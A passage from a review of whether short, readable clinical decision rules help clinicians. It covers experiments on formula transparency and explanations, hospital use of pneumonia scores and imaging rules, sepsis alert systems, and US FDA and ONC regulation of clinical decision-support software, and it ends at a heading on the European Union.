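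Some participants were given a model that used two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others were given one that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group saw the model's formula and half saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the model looked rather than how good it was.

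In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-variable formula were best at predicting the model's output. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so they could nearly work out the answer in their heads.

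The second was whether people followed the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-variable formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-variable model's predictions followed those, although they reported a quarter of a point more confidence in their model on a five-point scale. People with a model did better than the 252 who had none, but on average they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

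The third was whether people noticed a serious mistake. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they could be worth in such a small home. Participants who saw the formula were worse at catching the error, staying closer to the inflated price than participants who saw only the prediction. The number of variables made no clear difference.

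A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match typical American homes, had the same results. In both experiments, people who saw the full eight-variable formula did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that a readable formula with many variables can be worse for its users than no formula.

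The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. Its 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The measure, weight of advice, is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and revises to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, people gave no more weight to the open two-variable model than to the hidden eight-variable one. They also gave the same weight to advice that the researchers labelled as a human expert's. But this time, people who saw a formula caught the mistakes about as often as the others.

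Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that estimating the price first had made them look at it properly. In the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants, some people saw a warning in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the inflated price, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, the formula again made people worse at catching the mistake.

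These results weaken one argument for short rules. Rudin expects a judge who can read a short formula to notice what it leaves out and allow for it. In the apartment experiments, the two-variable formula left out the number of bedrooms, which was shown on the screen, yet people who saw the formula allowed for it less than people who did not. The argument is stronger for people who have time to study a model. The researchers found the troublesome apartments by seeing from the formula how much it would overvalue bathrooms, much as Caruana's team found the asthma pattern by looking at curves. A readable rule may therefore be more useful to a committee reviewing it than to a busy doctor applying it to a patient.

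Doctors might behave differently because they know far more about patients than most people know about apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results could differ with experts or medical tasks. They also point out that people may have distrusted a two-variable model because they could see six facts it ignored. A doctor using a three-item treatment rule can also see facts about the patient that the rule ignores.

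### Explanations for clinicians

Clinical experiments have more often kept the model the same and varied its explanation. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes a study of 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. Each made transfusion decisions for hypothetical patients, then saw a system's recommendation and could change the decision. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart showing each variable's contribution, or with an explanation in clinical terms. Every clinician used all three versions, in varied order.

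Clinicians accepted the advice more when it came with the clinical explanation than with the SHAP chart or on its own. Trust, satisfaction and ease of use were positively correlated with acceptance. Clinicians rated all three versions about equally cumbersome, so the explanation did not seem to add a burden. But acceptance helps patients only when the advice is right, and the study did not assess whether clinicians' final decisions were correct.

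Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how often lay people and doctors answered correctly. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In its first part, 623 lay people each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or harmless moles. An AI model also gave an answer for each photograph and was right for 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

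The AI's answer raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. Written explanations helped most on average, but they made people follow the AI whether or not it was right.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
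| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with showing only the AI's answer, adding a written explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. Explanations therefore raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation counts every error equally, although telling someone with melanoma that a mark is harmless is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor. Good explanations did not persuade people more reliably than poor ones. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among explanations that dermatologists had rated as low in quality.

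In the second part, 153 primary care physicians typed their own diagnoses for 12 photographs of skin diseases. They were right only 11.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestions, which raised their accuracy by 21.5 points. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the explanations, doctors' confidence more closely matched their accuracy.

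Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced doctors resist wrong advice, while lay people follow it. But the two groups did different tasks. The doctors also started at only 11.5% accuracy, so wrong advice could lower it by at most 11.5 percentage points, whereas lay people started near 70%. A study in which doctors usually know the answer would test their resistance better.

In both groups, people who saw the AI's suggestion before making up their own minds did worse when it was wrong. This fits the third apartment experiment, in which estimating first seemed to keep the formula from distracting people. It also supports Hatherley and colleagues' proposal that users should reach their own judgement before seeing the system's.

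Two smaller studies also found that explanations do not help everyone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin marks, first with an AI's predictions and then with explanations too. With explanations, average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% among the 51 who took part by webcam, and from 84.0% to 86.3% among the rest. However, only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change. In a study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), ten sonographers estimated a quantity in days from scans. The model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations.

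Asking clinicians which explanations they find useful may not identify the ones that help. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said an explanation was and how much it influenced them. Similarly, the apartment buyers said they were more confident in the two-variable model but did not follow it any more closely.

### Mental effort

Few studies have directly measured whether rules with fewer variables reduce cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, though advocates of short rules assume they do. In a thesis at the University of Pavia, Orlowska asked clinicians about two explanations for a model that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed: a SHAP chart and a small decision tree that approximated the model. Clinicians said the SHAP chart took less effort and was easier to understand, apparently because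 the contributions it shows add up.

This counts slightly against the view that trees are especially easy to read. A tree requires its reader to follow a path of conditions, while a SHAP chart can be read as a list. But the evidence is weak, because *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), from the same project, questioned only ten clinicians, and in both cases clinicians reported their own effort instead of researchers measuring it. Ease may also not be good in itself. The clinicians in Orlowska's study followed the model's advice 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions they saw were correct.

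The apartment experiments offer indirect evidence on effort, since the eight-variable formula overwhelmed people but the same model without a formula did not. They do not show whether doctors find three variables easier than fourteen. In the clinical experiments, researchers varied the explanation, not the length of the rule, and only the transfusion study concerned a choice of treatment. None of these experiments tested whether a short treatment rule leads clinicians to better decisions than a longer, more accurate one.

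A direct test would give clinicians a short rule and a long one for the same decision, include patients for whom a variable missing from the short rule matters, and record the clinicians' time, effort and choice of treatment. It would also have to record how often they followed each rule, because a less accurate rule can save more lives if clinicians follow it more often. In the four-group example, "Treat if A or B" saves 32.5 lives per 1,000 patients and "Treat if A" saves 30. If clinicians always followed the short rule but ignored the long one for more than about 8% of patients, chosen at random and left untreated, the short rule would save more lives. If they followed both equally, as the apartment buyers did, the long rule would still save more.

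## Whether simpler rules are used more in hospitals and clinics

The best test of whether clinicians use short rules more often than long ones would compare two rules for the same decision that differ only in length. Such pairs are rare in hospitals, but since 2003 doctors who treat pneumonia have had both a five-item score and a twenty-item score for the same purpose.

### Two scores for pneumonia

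CURB-65 and the Pneumonia Severity Index (PSI) are risk scores that estimate the chance that a patient who caught pneumonia outside hospital will die within 30 days. Doctors apply a threshold to the score to decide whom to admit.

CURB-65 gives one point each for new confusion, high blood urea, at least 30 breaths a minute, low blood pressure and being 65 or older. The PSI covers the same five areas and adds 15 more variables: sex, nursing home residence, temperature, pulse, five other blood measurements, fluid around the lungs on an x-ray and five chronic illnesses. It sorts patients into five classes, and the lowest three count as low risk.

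A 60-year-old with heart failure and low blood oxygen can score zero on CURB-65, but both problems add points on the PSI. In *CURB-65 for community-acquired pneumonia severity using severity index*, the PSI identified 92.5% of the patients who died and CURB-65 identified 78.0%, but CURB-65 gave fewer false alarms. If 91 of every 1,000 patients die, CURB-65 would label about 13 more of those 91 low-risk than the PSI would. In most studies the two scores are about equally accurate overall, though in some the PSI does better.

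The PSI also has more trial evidence than CURB-65. Aujesky, McCausland and colleagues (2009), in *Reasons Why Emergency Department Providers Do Not Rely on the Pneumonia Severity*, cite several randomised trials and other prospective studies in which doctors who used the PSI admitted fewer low-risk patients, and did so safely. Few studies have tested how CURB-65 affects admissions.

Guidelines differ on whether to recommend the PSI or CURB-65. According to Guideline Central's *Diagnosis and Treatment of Adults with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, two American specialist societies prefer the PSI for deciding on admission. They recommend the PSI strongly and CURB-65 conditionally, on weaker evidence. American emergency physicians accept either score but note that there is more evidence for the PSI (Guideline Central, 2020). In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE)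 recommends CURB-65 together with clinical judgement. It advises doctors to consider sending home patients with 0 or 1 point and admitting those with 3 or more. Hatton, Atkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support* that guideline groups who choose CURB-65 do so because it is simpler and predicts about as well.

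### Where hospitals could choose

Dutch guideline writers tell doctors to use either the PSI or the shorter CURB-65 for pneumonia but favour neither, so hospitals made their own choice. *Outcomes of community-acquired pneumonia using the Pneumonia Severity Index versus the CURB-65* (Kaal, op de Hoek and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey that reached 93% of the country's hospitals. Including university hospitals, 32 used CURB-65, 19 used the PSI and 16 used both. If hospitals had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 19 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. CURB-65 was therefore probably more popular, but just over half of these hospitals used the PSI at least some of the time.

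Doctors estimated that they used a score for 79% of patients, but this figure combines both scores, so it does not show whether they used the shorter one for more patients. More respondents used the scores to choose antibiotics (83%) than to decide on admission (49%).

Kaal and colleagues then compared 50,984 patients at 59 hospitals, leaving out the university hospitals. Within 30 days, 8.6% of patients at CURB-65 hospitals and 9.7% at PSI hospitals died. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the odds of death were 11% lower at the CURB-65 hospitals (95% confidence interval 4% to 17%). Admission rates were also slightly lower, at 77.2% against 79.9%, but this difference could be due to chance.

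If CURB-65 caused the lower mortality, a less informative rule would have done more good. Kaal and colleagues suggest that because CURB-65 classifies more patients as severe, doctors may have given them stronger antibiotics. But the insurance records did not include antibiotics, patients' scores, smoking status or the severity of each case. Hospitals using PSI also treated more people from the poorest neighbourhoods (36% against 24%). The difference in deaths is therefore weak evidence for CURB-65, though it gives some reassurance that the hospitals that chose it did no worse.

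### A four-item score that family doctors rarely record

In Britain, where CURB-65 is the only score with national backing, staff recorded it for about a quarter of patients at their first hospital review. Hatton and colleagues take this figure from NCEPOD's national enquiry, *Consolidation Required* (2023), which covered patients who came to hospital between October and December 2021 and deliberately included more of the severe cases. Doctors may skip the score when a patient obviously needs a bed, so the figure for milder cases could be higher. Hatton and colleagues also say that the vast majority of doctors cannot recall the score's five items.

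CRB65, an even shorter version for family doctors, leaves out urea and so needs no blood test. The British Thoracic Society recommended it in 2009, and NICE did so in December 2014. Launders, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Management Of Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, searched the records of 4,734 pneumonia cases that British family doctors handled themselves between 2009 and 2016. Doctors had recorded the score in 19 cases (0.4%). They recorded it in 2 of 3,994 cases before the NICE guideline and in 17 of 740 (2.3%) in the two years after it.

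Doctors recorded a breathing rate in only 3.6% of cases and whether the patient was confused in 0.2%, though they could have added up the four points in their heads without typing the result. Launders and colleagues suggest that doctors may not write down that a patient is not confused, or may find confusion hard to judge in a short consultation. Counting breaths also takes time.

### When doctors see the score and overrule it

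Even when doctors calculate a score, they may not follow its recommendation. Aujesky and colleagues studied 12 American emergency departments where researchers had worked hard to get doctors to use the PSI, with staff training, reminders for each patient and regular feedback. Doctors filled in a form with all 20 variables, which led them to a recommendation. Under the guideline, patients in the three low-risk classes were to be treated at home unless their blood oxygen was low.

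Doctors nevertheless admitted 258 of the 689 low-risk patients (37%). Their decisions followed the score more closely than this total suggests, as a breakdown by class shows:

| PSI class | Patients | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|
| I (lowest risk) | 277 | 14% |
| II | 252 | 44% |
| III | 160 | 68% |

Doctors overruled the recommendation for home treatment more often when a patient was closer to the threshold. They seem to have used the PSI as a rough guide to severity and applied their own, more cautious threshold for admission. They rarely overruled a recommendation to admit, sending home only 3% of higher-risk patients.

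When asked why they had admitted low-risk patients, the doctors cited another illness in 72% of cases. The most common was lung disease, including asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, neither of which is among the PSI's 20 variables. The doctors cited symptoms, vital signs or test results in 29% of cases, and another doctor's request to admit the patient in 19%.

If doctors overrule a rule because it leaves out something they care about, removing variables could make them follow it less. CURB-65, for example, includes no chronic illnesses, so doctors using it would have more grounds to overrule it. The evidence for this is indirect, because the study had no group of doctors using CURB-65.

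### Rules for x-rays and scans

Emergency clinicians also have several short rules for deciding whether an injured patient needs an x-ray or a scan. The Ottawa rules cover ankles and knees, the Canadian rules cover the head and neck, and NEXUS also covers the neck. Each consists of a few questions about the injury and a brief examination. These rules guide testing rather than treatment, but clinicians have to learn and apply them in the same way as short treatment rules.

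*Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 studies from 15 countries. The median share of clinicians who had heard of a rule ranged from 18% for the Ottawa knee rules to 84% for the Canadian neck rule. The share who said they used a rule always or most of the time was 57% for the ankle rules, 56% for the Canadian neck rule, 28% for the head rule and 18% for the knee rules. The ankle rules detect 99.4% of the injuries they are meant to find and the knee rules 98.5%, so accuracy does not explain the difference in use between them.

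Use of the same rule also varies enormously from one country to another:

| Country | Know the ankle rules | Use them | Know the knee rules | Use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 99% | 82% | 63% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 73% | 29% | 10% |
| France | 69% | 31% | 12% | 3% |
| Spain | 21% | 9% | 9% | 4% |

The ankle rules have the same number of items in every country, so length cannot explain why Canadian doctors were nine times as likely as Spanish doctors to use them. Awareness is not enough either, since 96% of doctors in the United States knew the rules but only 31% used them regularly. Many of these surveys are more than 20 years old, so current figures may be higher.

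Other answers suggest that ease matters somewhat. Among emergency physicians, 89% found the ankle rules easy to remember, compared with 60% for the Canadian neck rule. In Canada, 82% used the ankle rules and 57% used the neck rule. But the neck rule was newer, and missing a broken neck is much worse than missing a broken ankle, which might make doctors slower to rely on any rule.

In a survey of emergency physicians' objections to clinical rules in general, 15% called the rules too simple, 7% too time-consuming and 6% too difficult. The most common objection was fear of a lawsuit (17%). In a separate survey about the Canadian neck rule, 76% of emergency physicians considered the rule easy to use, but 63% cited its complexity as a barrier. The 63% is therefore probably a share of only the minority who did not use the rule.

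Hospitals have increased the use of these rules without changing the rules themselves. In one study cited by Kharel and colleagues, staff meetings, posters and pocket cards reduced requests for x-rays, and posters alone were enough to maintain the effect. In another, the hospital introduced a special request form, reminders and feedback to doctors, and let radiographers question requests. Doctors then documented the ankle rules more often and ordered fewer images.

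All these figures depend on how researchers measure use. In one survey, only 7% of clinicians said they regularly used NEXUS, but in other studies, patients' notes were consistent with its use 77% of the time. The notes probably overstate use, because a doctor can record that a patient's neck is not tender without thinking of NEXUS. The survey may have understated use, because it was mainly about the Canadian rules.

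### Software that does the work

When software calculates a rule from the patient's record, staff don't have to type in the variables, however many there are. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, is a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis in this way and alerts staff, who can open a page in the record and enter whether they think the patient has it.

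At five hospitals over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% they did so within three hours. With most such systems, clinicians respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them. Clinicians using TREWS confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of these hospitals. None fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They did not think knowing the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions. They had little time even for the feature that showed which measurements had influenced an alert, although doctors in surveys often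 say they want explanations.

They trusted the system for other reasons. They had watched it handle different patients, colleagues or department heads had recommended it, and they had seen studies of how well it performed. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled the doctor's own. Clinicians could also ask the developers questions and request changes. At their request, the system waited for a sign of organ failure before raising an alert, so that a doctor at the bedside could check it.

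The hospital had previously used a much simpler alert, which appeared when a patient met at least two of a short list of criteria for inflammation and one for organ failure. All the clinicians who compared the two preferred TREWS. They found the older alert unreliable and repetitive, and one doctor called it "irritating". This is the closest example of a hospital replacing a simple rule with a complex one for the same problem, but it is far from a fair test, because TREWS also came with better design, training and responsive developers. Henry and colleagues had no records of responses to the old alert, so they could not compare how often clinicians acted on each.

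The 20 people interviewed were also all users of the system at a single hospital, and one of the paper's affiliations is Bayesian Health, which develops clinical AI. The 89% response rate is stronger evidence because it covers five hospitals and everyone who received an alert.

Automatic calculation does not guarantee use. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the company that supplies many hospitals' record systems, also calculates its score automatically. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. The Epic model and TREWS differ in their training data, their definitions of sepsis and the support they received from hospitals. Both are complex, so the number of variables does not explain the difference in their use.

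### CARES-ML in Singapore

Singapore General Hospital has used a model called CARES-ML since 2023. Before an operation, it uses information from the patient's electronic record to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days or need more than 24 hours in intensive care. Thai (2026) studied 27 interviews with nurses and clinicians who had used it.

The clinicians thought CARES-ML could help with ambiguous cases but added little to their own judgement in routine ones. They distrusted it partly because they could not see what went into a prediction, and partly because there was little evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. The model's opacity was a drawback for these users, who cared how it worked.

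But users also complained that nobody had told them clearly what to do with a high score, the interface was fragmented, training was inconsistent, and the tool did not fit well with the way they worked. Few felt responsible for acting on the result because it was unclear whose job that was. Staff came to see using the tool as a procedure to complete rather than as part of caring for the patient.

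Thai attributes the extra mental effort to the interface, the workflow and the training. A five-variable model with the same screens and vague instructions would have had most of these problems. The hospital could also keep all the inputs and show users what they are and how the model combines them. Interviews cannot show which complaint mattered most, and the study does not measure how often staff acted on the predictions.

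### Prompts for choosing antibiotics

A prompt for choosing antibiotics may be the closest thing to a learned treatment rule in everyday use. Hatton and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned 59 American hospitals, with 96,451 patients, to have the prompt or not. Software estimated each pneumonia patient's risk of an infection resistant to several drugs. If a doctor was ordering a broad-spectrum antibiotic for a low-risk patient, the prompt recommended a standard one instead. It cut the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics by more than 25% without evident harm.

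Doctors therefore change their prescriptions in response to a calculation they did not do themselves. The prompt works as a treatment rule, but its developers did not learn from data which antibiotic gives each kind of patient the best outcome. Hatton and colleagues present software of that sort only as a hypothetical example. Rules such as the one for vasopressin in septic shock are still at the research stage.

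Automation can help short scores too. After an American health system began calculating a version of CURB-65 automatically, doctors treated significantly more pneumonia patients outside hospital. Hatton and colleagues point out that software removes the need to memorise a score, however complex. Where such software exists, short rules lose much of their practical advantage. In 2023 about 90% of English hospital trusts had electronic records, but only 10% to 30% had functions such as integrated prescribing, so a rule on a card still has an advantage in trusts without them.

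### Why the comparisons do not settle the matter

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians or hospitals to a short or long version of the same tool and counted how often they used it. CRB65 and CURB-65 are four-item and five-item versions of one score. British family doctors recorded CRB65 far less often than hospital staff recorded CURB-65, but because the settings differed, this is weak evidence about the effect of the extra item.

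Short and long rules also differ in age, cost and official backing, which can affect how widely they are used. Older tools have had longer to spread, and the PSI dates from 1997, six years before CURB-65. A hospital can copy a printed score for nothing but must pay to install and maintain a predictive model. The rise in CRB65 recording after the NICE guideline suggests that official backing matters, though the earlier British Thoracic Society recommendation had no visible effect. Under NICE's quality standard *Pneumonia* (2025), every adult with pneumonia caught outside hospital should have a CRB65 or CURB-65 assessment.

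Researchers cannot simply adjust for all of these. Guideline writers chose CURB-65 partly because it is short, so shortness could increase use through endorsement, and adjusting for endorsement would hide that part of the effect. Differences in integration with the record make short rules look less popular than they would if short and long rules both ran automatically. Developers keep a rule short when they expect people to calculate it by hand and allow hundreds of variables when software will do the calculation, so short rules tend to require more work from the user.

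### A trial that would answer the question

Researchers could derive two rules for the same decision from the same data, one with five variables and one with twenty, and give them the same name, screen, instructions and official backing. They would randomly assign each hospital to one rule. In half of the hospitals assigned each rule, clinicians would enter the values themselves, and in the other half software would fill them in. This would show whether the number of variables affects how often clinicians use a rule, and whether it still does when they don't have to enter the values.

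The main measurement would be the share of eligible patients for whom a clinician looked at the recommendation, taken from the software's log instead of from notes or surveys. Researchers would also record how often clinicians followed the recommendation and what happened to the patients.

Such a trial needs many hospitals, because staff in the same hospital tend to behave alike. The number of hospitals for each version is

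$$h = \frac{n\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]}{m}$$

Here n is the number of patients each version would need if every decision were independent, m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in use that lies between hospitals. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 50% to 60% requires an n of about 384. If hospitals' usual rates of use have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, ρ is about 0.05. With 100 patients per hospital, h is then 23, so the comparison needs 46 hospitals with manual entry and another 46 with automatic entry.

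If hospitals' rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, each version would need about 65 hospitals instead of 23. Use of the ankle rules differs greatly between countries, so the higher number may be more realistic. Researchers could reduce it by having every hospital start with one version and switch to the other on a random date, which compares each hospital with itself. The antibiotic trial recruited 59 hospitals, so such a study would be large but feasible.

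## What regulators ask for

No regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a treatment rule or risk score to use few variables. Officials look at what a tool is for, how quickly clinicians must act on it, what kind of data it uses and what its makers disclose. Using few variables can help indirectly by giving the makers less to document. A score that a doctor adds up from a printed card also involves no software to regulate.

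### The four US criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its makers intend it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. They may need the agency's clearance or approval before they sell it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets all of four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
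2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's blood pressure or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued it on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January after deleting a stray reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance is not binding, so makers can satisfy the law in other ways.

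The first criterion depends on the kind of data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose sensor are a pattern. The rules that Ferstad and colleagues learned for messaging young people with diabetes would therefore probably count as devices whether they used 48 variables or 13, because both sets of variables summarise sensor readings.

The third criterion matters more for treatment rules than for risk scores. The FDA accepts a list of treatment options, ranked or not, but considers a specific treatment directive to be more than a recommendation. A rule that offers doctors the three most common treatments for similar patients would meet this criterion more easily than one that names a single drug.

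### What makers should disclose

The fourth criterion comes closest to a demand for interpretability. To meet it, the FDA recommends that makers:

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- list the inputs, and explain how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
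- show the user relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

This advice applies "regardless of the complexity of the software", and the agency mentions machine learning among the methods a maker might describe. Clinicians do not have to be able to repeat the calculation. A well-documented neural network could qualify when a poorly documented five-item score does not.

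One of the agency's examples that fails in this way is software that reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report and lists options for follow-up. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision it supports is not urgent. The FDA still treats it as a device because the makers do not adequately disclose the inputs, whether the test data were independent, or the key variables behind each recommendation. Another example, software that ranks treatments for depression, fails even though its makers disclose the inputs, because users cannot read the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

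The makers of a complex model could use a post-hoc explanation, such as a SHAP chart, to report the key variables. The agency sets no standard for how closely the explanation must match the model, so software that meets the criterion is still open to the criticism that such explanations can mislead.

The FDA also advises makers to avoid information overload and put the most important information first, which is easier with five inputs than with 200. But it wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". A three-item dosing rule for a drug that the kidneys remove could fall short of this if it leaves out kidney function.

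### Urgent decisions

The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which increases when people have to act fast.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated urgency as part of the third criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), moving it to the fourth does not change the overall approach, and the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

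Several of the urgent tools that the FDA would regulate have very few inputs:

| Tool | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Alerts staff that a patient is deteriorating | Hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate |
| Recommends an antidote for digoxin (a heart drug) poisoning | Symptoms, earlier diagnosis, digoxin level |
| Indicates whether to start a drug after a suspected stroke | A radiologist's score from a head scan |

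The agency also lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis. A program that calculated the three-item qSOFA and alerted staff would therefore be a device, as would a machine-learning system such as TREWS. The vasopressin rule for septic shock would probably be one too.

Supporters of short rules could argue that a doctor can check three items in seconds, so lack of time is a weaker reason to regulate a short rule than a long one. The apartment experiments partly support the agency, since people who saw a two-variable formula were no better at catching its serious mistakes than people who saw only its output. But the participants were not clinicians, and no study has tested the agency's assumption by giving doctors short and long rules for the same urgent decision.

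### The cardiovascular example

One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The agency leaves this program alone but would regulate two other versions. One adds data on genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation, and the other predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

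The agency's reading of the criteria explains both exceptions. Medical information meets the second criterion only if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care, and the genetic data lack that support. These data can also fail the first criterion, because the agency treats sets of genetic variants as patterns. The 24-hour forecast uses the same four inputs as the original, but a doctor who receives it may have to act at once.

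The number of inputs does not affect whether the agency regulates the program. Nothing in the agency's reasoning suggests that it would start to do so if the makers added cholesterol and diabetes, which are both routine and well supported. Replacing the BNP test with an unestablished genetic test would bring the program under regulation without adding any inputs.

The program is not strictly exempt, because software that gives one specific output does not meet the third criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency can change this policy without a new law, so software makers have less security than under the exemption.

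The same policy covers simple treatment rules. The FDA would leave alone software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, unless it also analysed spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample absorbs or emits light) to diagnose the infection. The prompt that cut the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics in American hospitals made a similar recommendation, though the agency might consider some pneumonia decisions too urgent for the policy to apply.

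### Thirty-one items, soon to go

A second US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has regulated what hospitals can find out about predictive tools. ONC certifies health-record software. The scheme is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the scheme reaches over 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

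Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a physician's blog, these include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

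The rule could also cover simple tools. According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, a tool counted as predictive if it learned or derived relationships to produce its output, and algebraic equations could qualify. A five-variable score with points learned from patient data could therefore need the same 31 items as a neural network.

In December 2024 ONC encouraged clinicians to use the list, advising them in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, under a new administration, the agency proposed to abolish the requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December 2026. It removes both the 31 items and the duty to manage risks.

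ONC's main reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the proposal cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The government expects the rule's changes to certification, including this one, to save $1.55 billion in total. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 ONC had proposed to remove, and revises seven. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, broadly welcomed the result.

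A large majority of public comments opposed removing the 31 items. Some argued that the items' main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety, not bedside clinicians. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves only the rule against discrimination. In a comment on the proposal, the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) called the requirements some of the only federal safeguards for transparency in healthcare AI.

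ONC's first reason is consistent with the interviews about TREWS, in which clinicians had little time even for the feature that showed what had influenced an alert. But it does not answer the objection, because low use of the information at the bedside is little evidence of how much a hospital's purchasing committee relies on it. Hospitals can still demand the 31 items in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a large hospital system can insist on this more easily than a small clinic.

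A short rule makes up for little of the lost information. Anyone can see the inputs of a five-variable score, but they cannot tell from the formula who funded it, which patients' data it was developed from or how well it worked at other hospitals.

### The European Union

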